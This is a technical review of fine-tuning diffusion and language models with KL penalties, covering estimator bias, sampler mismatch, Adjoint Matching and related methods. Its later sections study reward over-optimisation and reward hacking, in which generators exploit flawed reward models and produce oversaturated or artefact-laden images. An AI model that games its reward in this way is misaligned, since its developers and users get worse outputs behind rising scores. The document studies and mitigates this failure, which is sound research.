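A KL penalty moves training toward the right target only if the algorithm follows the penalty's gradient correctly. A language model can produce too many texts for the divergence to be computed exactly, so training estimates it from samples. Let ρ be a token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the current model. The K1 estimator is −log ρ, and K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ. Both are correct on average, and K3 usually varies less.

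*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an estimator that is correct on average can still give a wrong gradient. Changing the model's weights affects that average in two ways: it changes the estimate for a given text, and it changes which texts the model writes. Adding the estimator to the training loss captures only the first effect, and subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. With K1 the first effect averages to zero, so K1 works in the reward but adds only noise in the loss. K3 gives a biased gradient in either place.

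| Estimator | Where the code puts it | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

The last row is the usual choice in GRPO, the language-model algorithm that Flow-GRPO adapts. For a single-token output, its gradient is that of the reversed penalty, KL(p_base ‖ q), so training would aim at that penalty's target, which can be less varied than the usual one. With K3 in the reward, the gradient penalises the usual divergence but rewards the reversed one. Training then favours dropping outputs that the base model produces, which may explain the collapse.

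Shah and colleagues trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Training with K1 in the loss was unstable at two of four values of β for one model and at three of four for the other. Training with GRPO's version was stable despite its bias, so stability is poor evidence that training has the right target. Settings with correct gradients gave better results on the training task and on unrelated science questions.

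Image models avoid part of this problem. Flow-GRPO computes the divergence of each denoising step exactly, as the squared distance between the two models' predicted means divided by twice the variance of the step's noise. But it places this penalty in the loss, which does not account for how a change in an early step alters the states that later steps start from. The penalty also depends on the sampler. When the noise is small, halving its standard deviation roughly quadruples the penalty for the same change in the network.

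### A different temperature for every prompt

Flow-GRPO and many similar methods divide each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation σ. If σ stays fixed, training maximises

(average of r)/σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · [average of r − βσ · KL].

The factor 1/σ outside the brackets doesn't change which distribution is best, so the target for that prompt is the reweighted distribution at temperature βσ. If β is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1 for one prompt and 0.05 for another, the effective temperatures are 0.5 and 0.025. A score gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.1 for the first prompt and by 7.4 for the second.

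If rewards are normally distributed, the KL divergence of the target from the base model is 1/(2β²) for every prompt. The model therefore moves equally far from the base model whether a prompt's images differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. The spread σ can also change during training. With a yes/no reward, σ falls from 0.5 when half the images pass to 0.1 when 99 percent pass, so the effective temperature falls to a fifth of its earlier value.

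Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that this division causes some reward hacking, because it turns tiny and possibly meaningless score gaps into large updates. They replace each image's score with its win rate, the share of other images in the group that it beats according to a pairwise judge. This improved results by 5.84 percent on their own benchmark. If the judge ranks the images clearly, win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.3 for every prompt, so the temperature no longer varies much between prompts. But near-identical images can still get win rates from 0 to 1 if the judge consistently prefers some of them for a trivial reason.

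A simpler remedy is to divide all rewards by the same number, such as their standard deviation across all prompts, so that every prompt has the same temperature. Zheng and colleagues mention this as an option for DiffusionNFT.

### Training with noise and sampling without it

Policy-gradient methods usually need a sampler that adds noise at each step, but developers often deploy the fine-tuned model with a faster deterministic sampler. The two samplers produce the same distribution when the network's estimates are exact. Fine-tuning can make their distributions differ, because it rewards the outputs of the noisy sampler and does not require the network to remain consistent with any noising process.

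In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues study the resulting gap in reward. They first analyse a one-dimensional model where the data are normally distributed, the reward is −(x − 1)² and fine-tuning can only shift the output. If the noising process runs for a time T, the gap is at most about 1/(2T) for diffusion models that add noise without shrinking the data. For those that shrink the data as they add noise, it falls like exp(−T²/2). Their bound for more general models grows with the amount of sampling noise and doesn't vanish at large T, so it doesn't show that the gap is small.

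They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 steps, using ImageReward as the reward. A noise level of 1 is standard. The average score before training was 0.320.

| Noise level in training | Score without sampling noise | Score with sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.918 |
| 1.2 | 0.915 | 1.031 |
| 1.5 | 0.771 | 0.907 |

Deterministic sampling kept most of the improvement, and slightly more noise than usual during training helped both samplers. In a longer run with PickScore as the reward, the gap between the two samplers on ImageReward fell from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 steps. Sheng and colleagues conclude that gaps narrow as training proceeds. But the gap on PickScore stayed near 0.1. The scores were 20.82 and 20.73 at the start, and 22.42 and 22.32 at step 1,400. Soon afterwards training collapsed, and the scores fell to 18.92 with noise and 17.04 without.

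The gap can also reverse. FLUX.1 trained with MixGRPO, which adds noise in only some of the steps, scored higher with deterministic sampling. Two samplers can have similar average rewards but produce different distributions, and these experiments did not compare the distributions. DiffusionNFT can avoid the mismatch between training and inference samplers by training on images from the deterministic sampler that users will run.

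### One training cost, cheap samples

A fine-tuned model generates each image with the same compute as the base model, and users don't need to run the reward model. Bhatnagar's break-even point against best-of-16, about 134,000 prompts, assumed 1,000 GPU-hours of training, and newer methods have reduced the training compute needed. On the same base model, Wan and colleagues needed only a tenth as many steps to match the GenEval reward that Flow-GRPO reached after 500. If GPU-hours fell by the same factor, the break-even point would drop to about 13,400 prompts.

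The reduction in computation can be larger for video. On a video model with 13 billion parameters, DiffusionART reached a given visual-quality score in 63 GPU-hours, compared with 1,401 for DiffusionNFT. Training can also reduce the computation needed for each later sample. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained no longer needs classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, so generation takes about half the computation. The disadvantage is that the reward and the strength of its influence become part of the weights. A developer has to train the model again to change the temperature, whereas a steering method can change it for each request.

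## Fine-tuning a diffusion model to match the reweighted distribution

A KL penalty keeps a fine-tuned diffusion model close to its base model, but even optimal training with this penalty may not produce the reweighted distribution. The usual penalty compares how the two models denoise from a given starting noise, and training leaves the distribution of starting noises unchanged. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) showed that matching the reweighted distribution exactly generally requires a different distribution of starting noises. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal et al., 2025) derived what fine-tuning produces without that change, and introduced a way to match the reweighted distribution exactly from ordinary starting noise.

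### Initial-noise bias

Suppose β is 1 and a base model has only two starting noises, each used half the time. The first leads equally often to image A (reward 0) or image B (reward 2). The second always leads to image C (reward 0).

| Distribution | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Reweighted distribution | 9.6% | 71.1% | 19.3% | 1.42 |
| Best fine-tuned model with fixed starting noise | 6.0% | 44.0% | 50% | 0.88 |

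From the first noise, the fine-tuned model correctly produces B e² (about 7.4) times as often as A. But the second noise still comes up half the time and can lead only to C, so the model produces C far too often. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the target is 0.24 nats, and more training would not reduce it.

In general, the best fine-tuned model reweights the images that each noise can lead to, but it normalises the result separately for each noise:

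p(noise, image) = p_base(noise, image) · exp(r(image)/β − V(noise)),

where V(noise) is the value function at the start of generation. Subtracting V cancels the advantage of promising noises, so they come up no more often than before. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues write the result as p_base(x₀, x₁) · exp(r(x₁) + V(x₀, 0)), with x₀ for the noise and x₁ for the image. Their V is a cost, so it has the opposite sign.

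The bias grows with the influence of the starting noise on the image. Suppose the "image" is a single number with a standard normal distribution, its correlation with the starting noise is ρ, and the reward is proportional to the number. Fine-tuning then shifts the average by only 1 − ρ² times as much as the exact target does, which is 75 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 19 percent at 0.9. With a deterministic sampler, the noise completely determines the image, so V(noise) equals r(image)/β and the best model under this penalty is the base model.

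Language models that generate text one token at a time don't have this problem. Every text for a given prompt starts from the same state, the prompt, and all the randomness comes from token choices that training can change. The value at the start is therefore log Z for every text, and the best model samples exactly from the reweighted distribution.

### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by adding enough fresh noise during generation to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. They call such a sampler memoryless. If the base sampler is memoryless, it produces the same distribution of images from every starting noise, so V(noise) is always log Z and the formula gives the reweighted distribution. In the example, a memoryless base sampler would produce A, B and C 25, 25 and 50 percent of the time from either noise, so fine-tuning could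 reach the exact target from both.

In a common form of flow matching, a noisy image at time t is t times the clean image plus 1 − t times the noise. The memoryless schedule for the strength of the fresh noise is

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t).

The noise level is infinite at the start, about 1.41 halfway through and zero at the end. The early steps therefore erase the starting noise, while the last steps barely disturb the nearly finished image. For diffusion models, this is the schedule DDPM already uses. Flow-matching models and DDIM usually run without fresh noise, so developers have to switch samplers for training.

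They can switch back afterwards. Part of each sampling step moves the image along the score, multiplied by σ²/2 + η, where η depends only on the time and the noising scheme. Exact steering adds σ²∇V. The two multipliers are equal only when σ² = 2η, which gives the schedule above. In that case, the fine-tuned network's score is the base score plus ∇V, which is the correct score for the reweighted distribution at every noise level. Any sampler can use it, including a deterministic one. Some other schedules are also memoryless, but they don't allow this change of sampler.

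Domingo-Enrich and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a one-dimensional model. Training with a constant noise strength of 0.2 or 1 gave the wrong distribution, while the memoryless schedule gave the right one. They also tried a constant strength of 1 on a text-to-image model. When each model generated images with the same noise schedule used to train it, the average ImageReward score was 0.01 for the constant strength and 0.88 for the memoryless schedule. The bias would lead to a lower reward, but a poorly chosen noise level could also have made training harder.

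### How Adjoint Matching works

Adjoint Matching is an algorithm for finding the missing term, ∇V. It requires a differentiable reward model and repeats four steps:

1. **Generate.** Produce images with the current model and the memoryless schedule, and store the noisy images along each path.
2. **Score.** Compute the gradient of r/β at each finished image.
3. **Carry the gradient back.** Propagate it along the stored path, using the derivatives of the base model's steps. The result, g(t), estimates how a small change to the noisy image at time t would alter the final reward.
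4. **Regress.** Train the network's velocity at each stored point towards the base velocity plus (σ²/2) · g(t).

Because training minimises a squared error, the network learns the average of g over all the paths through a given noisy image. At the optimum, this average is exactly ∇V. The half-finished image from the earlier example leads equally often to a reward of 0 or 4 before fine-tuning. At β = 1, the gradient of V gives the better ending e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of the other. A perfectly fine-tuned model would also produce the better ending about 55 times as often, so a plain average over its own paths has the right weights. The algorithm therefore never has to compute exp(r/β), which is unstable at low temperatures.

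Older adjoint methods also differentiate through the fine-tuned model and the KL penalty. Adjoint Matching leaves out the resulting extra terms because they average to zero at the optimum. Each iteration therefore takes less compute than in the continuous version of those methods, and the updates can be less noisy. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the exact solution is the only critical point of their objective. The proof allows the velocity to be any function, but a real network has limited capacity and training time.

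Their experiments also depart from the theory. They used 40 steps and replaced the infinite initial noise with a large finite value. They kept the noise slightly too high near the end because this sped up training. For each path, they trained on all of the last ten steps but only ten of the first thirty. They also capped the loss, so about three quarters of the terms from the first ten steps had no effect on the network. The fine-tuned model may therefore follow its target less closely in composition than in detail.

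### Results on a text-to-image model

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a flow-matching model using ImageReward and compared the results with those of DRaFT-1 and ReFL, which back-propagate the reward without a KL penalty. The table shows scores for noiseless sampling without classifier-free guidance. HPSv2 was not used in training. Diversity measures how different the images for the same prompt look.

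| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.92 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| ReFL | 0.71 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1, 1,000 iterations | 0.63 | 21.92 | 38.52 |
| DRaFT-1, 4,000 iterations | 1.25 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint Matching, reward weight 1,000 | 0.45 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, reward weight 12,500 | 0.78 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At its highest reward weight, Adjoint Matching matched the full DRaFT-1 run's HPSv2 score within the margin of error and kept much more diversity. Stopping DRaFT-1 early preserved similar diversity but gave a lower HPSv2 score. Adjoint Matching ran fewer iterations, but each took more than four times as long, so total training time was similar, at roughly 40 hours on two A100 GPUs.

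These results show a better trade-off between reward and diversity, but they don't show that the model reached the reweighted distribution. The researchers also trained with two older adjoint methods that have the same theoretical optimum. With the same reward weight of 12,500, the older methods scored −0.25 and −0.55 on ImageReward and Adjoint Matching scored 0.78, so at most one of the three can have reached the optimum.

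Probably none of the fine-tuned models matched its target distribution. A reward weight of 12,500 means a temperature of 0.00008, so even a large KL divergence from the base model incurs almost no penalty. Choosing the best of a million base images gives a divergence of at most 12.8 nats, for a penalty of about 0.001. The exact target maximises the average reward minus this penalty, so its average ImageReward score must be at least that of best-of-a-million minus 0.001. In earlier tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, choosing the best of four images raised the score by about 0.7. If scores are normally distributed, choosing the best of a million would raise it nearly five times as much, whereas Adjoint Matching raised it by 1.7. The reward weight in these experiments therefore seems to have controlled how far the model moved in a limited training run, more than which distribution it finally matched.

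*Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Shin, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation in each iteration of Adjoint Matching. It measures the penalty against a simple linear process instead of the base model, and adjusts the reward to keep the same optimum. The algorithm can then generate a finished image with a fast deterministic sampler, add noise to it to obtain the intermediate states, and calculate g(t) from a formula. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it trained up to four times faster than Adjoint Matching. With PickScore as the reward, it reached a PickScore of 23.16, compared with 23.00 for Adjoint Matching.

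The adjusted reward includes the base model's score function at the finished image, which the algorithm has to estimate. Shin and colleagues chose a biased estimate with lower variance. They prove that the exact solution is a fixed point of the ideal algorithm, so training would stay there if it reached it, but they don't guarantee that it would.

### Changing the starting noise

Uehara and colleagues instead remove the bias by reweighting the starting noises with exp(V(noise)), as exact steering does. In the example with A, B and C, the first noise would be drawn 80.7 percent of the time instead of 50. Fine-tuning from the reweighted noises gives the exact target distribution. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) develops the theory rigorously.

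Their algorithm, ELEGANT, first trains a network to estimate V(noise), then a second diffusion process to produce the new starting noises, and finally the generator. At low temperatures, exp(r/β) becomes numerically unstable, so Uehara and colleagues recommend predicting the average reward instead. This gives the right answer if the rewards vary around their average in the same way for every noise. In the example, they don't, because the second noise has only one outcome, so the shortcut would use the first noise 73 percent of the time and produce B in 64 percent of cases instead of 71. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the noise distribution moves the difficulty elsewhere and requires an extra model.

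A deterministic generator can be made to match the reweighted distribution by changing only its starting noise. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2025) applies this to generators that need only one or a few steps. The method leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small add-on network to shift each starting noise. If the shifted noises had probabilities proportional to p(noise) · exp(r(image)/β), the images would follow the reweighted distribution exactly.

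The practical version is less exact because Eyring and colleagues drop a term from the KL divergence between the old and new noise. This term penalises squeezing many noises together, and dropping it is reasonable if neighbouring noises move by nearly the same amount. But their bound on the error grows with the number of values in each noise. With 16,384 values, the bound is about 88 nats even if the shifts of any two noises differ by at most a tenth of the distance between them. The remaining penalty is half the squared distance that each noise moves, so the algorithm can choose the best shift for each noise separately. As a result, it moves samples towards high rewards instead of reweighting them.

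### Many small reweightings

*Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) avoids reward gradients by splitting the exponential factor into N small factors. Each round generates images from the current model, computes their rewards and trains the next model on a slightly reweighted distribution. When the change is small enough, the correction to the score depends only on the covariance between the reward and the direction from the noisy image to the clean one, so the reward model only has to return a number.

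The half-finished image with possible rewards of 0 and 4 shows why small changes help. Its exact value at β = 1 is 3.33. A single step uses the average reward under the base model and gives 2. Four smaller steps, each using the average under the distribution reached so far, add up to 3.06, and ten steps give 3.23. The error in each step shrinks like 1/N², so the total error shrinks like 1/N if the network learns every correction perfectly. In practice, training errors from each round also carry over to the next. Pachebat and colleagues tested the method only on a two-dimensional mixture of bell curves.

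*Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* uses the same covariance as a first approximation and gives the full correction as a series of higher-order terms. It does not need reward gradients or back-propagation through the sampling path. Its tests include molecular physics problems and Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the results were competitive with other fine-tuning methods. This makes it a more practical candidate for image generators, but images can earn competitive rewards without following the exact target distribution.

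Many fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how they estimate ∇V. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a wide range of them as regression towards the sum of the base score and an estimate of ∇V. Differentiating the reward of a predicted clean image gives a biased estimate with little random error. Finishing the image and using only its reward value avoids this bias, but the estimates vary much more. Lee and colleagues used this comparison to simplify existing algorithms, and one redesign trained five times faster than a recent method on GenEval.

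A better estimate of ∇V does not by itself remove initial-noise bias. The ideal distribution multiplies the base probability by exp(V) at every step, including the first, so removing the bias requires either reweighted starting noises or a memoryless sampler.

### Deterministic control and a different target

Some methods give up the exact target to avoid simulating noisy paths. VGG-Flow treats fine-tuning as steering a deterministic flow, with a penalty for departing from the base velocity. It estimates the direction in which value increases from the reward of the predicted clean image, plus a small learned correction. Lee and colleagues found that the correction had almost no effect, so the prediction's bias remains. Even with perfect estimates, deterministic steering would not generally produce the reweighted distribution, because each starting noise leads to only one sample, with no alternative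 outcomes to reweight.

*WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adopts such a target. Its method, Wasserstein-tilted flow maps, moves each sample to the point that best balances reward against the amount of steering needed to get there. Unlike reweighting, the method can change the relative odds of two images with equal rewards.

Mammadov and colleagues calculated both ideal distributions in a one-dimensional test, without training a network. The base distribution was a bell curve, and the reward was a bump placed at various distances from the curve's centre. The transport target had the higher average reward, and its advantage grew as the bump moved into regions where the base model rarely produced samples. This is useful if the reward is accurate in those regions, but it also weakens the base model's protection against an unreliable reward.

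The method is fast because it uses a flow map, a network that can jump between two points on a generation path in one evaluation. On a text-to-image model trained with HPSv2, it scored 0.401 with four steps, while Adjoint Matching scored 0.357 with 50. It reached Adjoint Matching's best score with 47 times less computation and Flow-GRPO's with 280 times less. These figures exclude the computation needed to make the flow map.

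The method also scored higher on PickScore and matched Adjoint Matching on ImageReward with four steps. On a separate ImageNet test, however, a rival flow-map method scored higher on both of these reward models but lower on HPSv2. The large image experiments also used a simplified reward gradient, so they don't exactly solve the transport problem either.

### Checking whether the distribution is right

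Researchers can check a fine-tuning method directly on small examples. If the base distribution is a mixture of bell curves and the reward is linear, the reweighted distribution is another mixture whose centres and proportions have exact formulas. Researchers can then compare the model's whole distribution with the exact one, as Pachebat and colleagues set out to do. This test can expose a wrong formula or a biased algorithm, but it provides little evidence of how well a large network will learn the same correction for images.

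At image scale, the comparisons of Adjoint Matching, its efficient variant and Wasserstein-tilted flow maps report scores from the training reward and other reward models, and some also report diversity. None of these measurements can verify that a model samples from the reweighted distribution. In the example with A, B and C, swapping the correct shares of A and C would give the wrong distribution, because the two have equal rewards and should keep the base model's ratio of one to two. But the swap would not change the average reward or the chance of drawing the same image twice.

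At moderate temperatures, a developer could partly check the fine-tuned model by sorting a large batch of base images into categories, weighting each image by exp(r/β), and comparing each category's weighted share with its share of the fine-tuned model's images. A clear mismatch would reveal an error if the batch had a large enough effective sample size, but agreement would not rule out errors within each category. At a temperature as low as 0.00008, the check would be useless because a single base image would usually have nearly all the weight.

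The proof for Adjoint Matching also assumes a perfect base model, complete optimisation and infinitely small time steps. With an imperfect base network, p_base depends on the sampler. Classifier-free guidance, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues applied only after fine-tuning, changes the distribution again.

Their measurements show that the size of the time steps also matters. With 200 steps, the base model's average ImageReward score was nearly the same with memoryless noise (−0.85) as without noise (−0.87). With the 40 steps used in training, the score was −1.38 with memoryless noise and −0.92 without it. The fine-tuning algorithm was therefore learning from noticeably worse images than the same network produced without noise.

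## What happens when the reward model is wrong

An exact sampler reproduces a reward model's preferences faithfully, including its mistakes. To see how steering affects those mistakes, write the score as

r(x) = u(x) + e(x),

where u(x) is the quality that people wanted, in the same units as the score, and e(x) is the reward model's error. Reweighting depends only on this sum, so a point of error raises a sample's probability exactly as much as a point of quality.

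### When errors are mild

Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed under the base model, with standard deviations s_u and s_e. Multiplying a normal density by exp(x/β) shifts its mean by its variance divided by β and leaves its spread unchanged. Average quality therefore rises by s_u²/β and average error by s_e²/β.

With s_u = 1, s_e = 0.5 and β = 0.5, average quality rises by 2 and average error by 0.5. Error therefore makes up a fifth of the 2.5 rise in average score, and this share is the same at every temperature. The KL divergence from the base model is 2.5 nats. A perfect reward model would have raised quality by 2.24 at the same divergence, so the error reduces the possible gain by about a tenth, but stronger steering still gives better images.

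If quality and error are correlated but jointly normal, average quality changes by the covariance between quality and score, divided by β. When the reward model overrates poor images badly enough, this covariance is negative and quality falls from the start. Neither case produces the usual experimental pattern, in which quality first rises and then falls.

### Rare images with large errors

A small change to the four-image example produces that pattern. The four original rewards are correct, and there is now a fifth, garbled image that the base model produces once in 10,000 samples. Its true quality is 0, but the reward model scores it 10.

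| Distribution | Share of garbled image | Mean reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reweighted, β = 2 | 0.9% | 1.30 | 1.21 |
| Reweighted, β = 1.3 | 8.5% | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| Reweighted, β = 1 | 39% | 4.99 | 1.07 |
| Reweighted, β = 0.5 | 99.9% | 10.0 | under 0.01 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.16% | 2.54 | 2.53 |

Quality peaks near β = 1.3 and then collapses, while the mean reward keeps rising. Best-of-16 does far better than the exact target at any temperature because it can make an image at most 16 times as likely, so sampling the target more accurately would make the results worse.

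The preference for attractive faces is a different kind of error. It affects ordinary images, so it can change the results even when steering is weak.

### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. It proves that if the reward itself is heavy-tailed under the base model, a distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero.

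The proof makes extreme rewards slightly more common. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion samples. Raising their share to 1 percent increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the share of errors above 100,000 to 0.01 percent gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0024 nats. At that divergence, the average of a normally distributed quality score can rise by at most 0.07 standard deviations. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent a large rise in reward with almost no gain in quality.

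The reweighted distribution doesn't exist in this case, because Z is infinite at every temperature. A real reward model has a highest possible score, so its reweighted distribution exists, but a few samples with extreme errors can hold most of the probability. Filtering, which keeps only samples above a reward threshold, has a similar problem. Kwa and colleagues show that if error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted samples returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

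If the tails of both error and quality fall off fast enough, as those of a normal distribution do, and error is independent of quality, stronger steering keeps improving quality. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores looked mostly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and require a KL divergence of 13 nats. Image reward models may behave differently, and Kwa and colleagues expect that error and quality are not independent in practice.

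Light-tailed errors do not help much unless they are independent of quality. In an example adapted from the paper, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores images perfectly if their quality is more than one standard deviation from average. For all other images, its errors are light-tailed, with mean 0 and variance 4 at every level of quality. The highest scores belong mostly to middling images with large positive errors, so average quality never rises more than one standard deviation above the base model's, however low β is.

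### Over-optimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models and then measured the true quality of outputs optimised against them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score followed

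best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d),

where the constants a and b differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls, while the proxy's own score continues to rise. Reinforcement learning used more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. But the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar for the two methods, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise.

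At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in these experiments it offered little benefit over stopping early. *Flow-GRPO* obtained better image quality with a penalty, which is compatible with this result because the image models trained with and without the penalty probably ended at different divergences. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the fall in gold score comes from dependence between error and quality, because the reward models they examined did not have heavy tails.

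Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

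where p is the chance that a given response suits the prompt.

The first limit, σ√(2K), is the gain that a perfect reward would give at divergence K. The second limit arises because the votes provide no information about responses that nobody compared. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the gain is at most about that of a perfect best-of-n selection with n = 2pM. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about a fifth and justifies about 4.6 more nats of divergence.

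To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each of 128 test prompts, they applied best-of-n and exponential reweighting to a pool of 8,192 responses. The highest true reward followed the square root of log M closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the results support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. They did not test fine-tuning or human votes.

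The theory explains why gains level off, but not why they later fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, each response's score is its average true reward given all the votes. A policy's expected score then equals its expected quality, so optimising the score cannot lower quality on average. If quality falls, the real reward model must lack this property on the outputs that optimisation produces.

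### Image generators trained on flawed rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. It compared four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector.

Training on each reward mainly improved the measures closely related to it. Training on HPSv2 raised aesthetic scores but lowered prompt accuracy and produced oversaturated colours, and most measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the prompt-matching judge produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects but lowered aesthetic and preference scores. Combining HPSv2 with the detector gave steadier improvements, but the colours were still oversaturated.

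All four rewards led to structural artefacts, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models can detect these flaws, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, but one was clean and the other had artefacts. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
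|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, HPSv2's result is indistinguishable from guessing, while the aesthetic predictor did significantly worse than guessing. The detector gave most pairs the same score, so training on it does little to teach the generator to avoid artefacts.

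Hong and colleagues' own scorer, ArtifactReward, prompts a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". An algorithm refined the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. If those images overlap with the test pairs, the 80 percent figure is optimistic.

The next table shows GPT-4o's ratings of the larger Janus-Pro model, with 7 billion parameters, after training with and without ArtifactReward.

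| Reward used in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

HPSv2 alone made images prettier but less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its original level but removed over half of the aesthetic gain, a loss that Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. With the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, every reward improved all three ratings, even without ArtifactReward. A flawed reward may therefore harm a strong generator even if it helps a weaker one.

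*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weak scorer can mislead training. In its tests, CLIP predicted human choices with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for HPS and 88 percent for the best scorer. Over 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose 7.3 percent, while the HPS score fell 2.8 percent and the best scorer's rating fell 4.4 percent.

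They also argue that a weighted sum of rewards can still lead to reward hacking, because good images can score higher on some prompts than on others. Pushing every prompt towards the same high target encourages exploits where real improvement is no longer possible. In their loss, however, the target is a constant and has no effect on the gradient, so the harm must come from continuing to maximise the reward. They instead give each prompt its own targets, taken from the best combinations of scores among images generated for it. When the scorers are weak, these targets come from images generated before training, so they are scores the generator has already reached.

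### Combining rewards in the Arena study

Ban and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the results with the base model on 1,000 prompts. Training on the Arena reward model alone gave a win rate of 0.507 at the best checkpoint, and the full recipe reached 0.660. The older combination of rewards released with DiffusionNFT, which includes PickScore and HPSv2, had a win rate of 0.290, so adding more rewards is not enough to beat the base model.

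The recipe adds two rewards based on checklists. The first measures whether the image contains what the prompt describes. A language model breaks each prompt into an average of 18 yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answers them. If an object is missing, questions about its colour or position automatically fail. Training on this reward alone gave a win rate of 0.366, but combining it with the Arena reward gave 0.589.

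The second reward penalises unrequested additions. Without it, the model sometimes inserted extra objects to make a required concept easier to recognise. For example, when prompted for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the model also put a solid wooden horse on the table. But an addition is not always a mistake. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style may welcome some flowers.

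An automatic classifier therefore labels each prompt strict, neutral or open, and this penalty applies only to the strict ones, about 31 percent of the training prompts. Limiting the penalty to these prompts raised the win rate from 0.605 to 0.642. People agreed with the classifier about whether a prompt was strict on 89.5 percent of 400 prompts.

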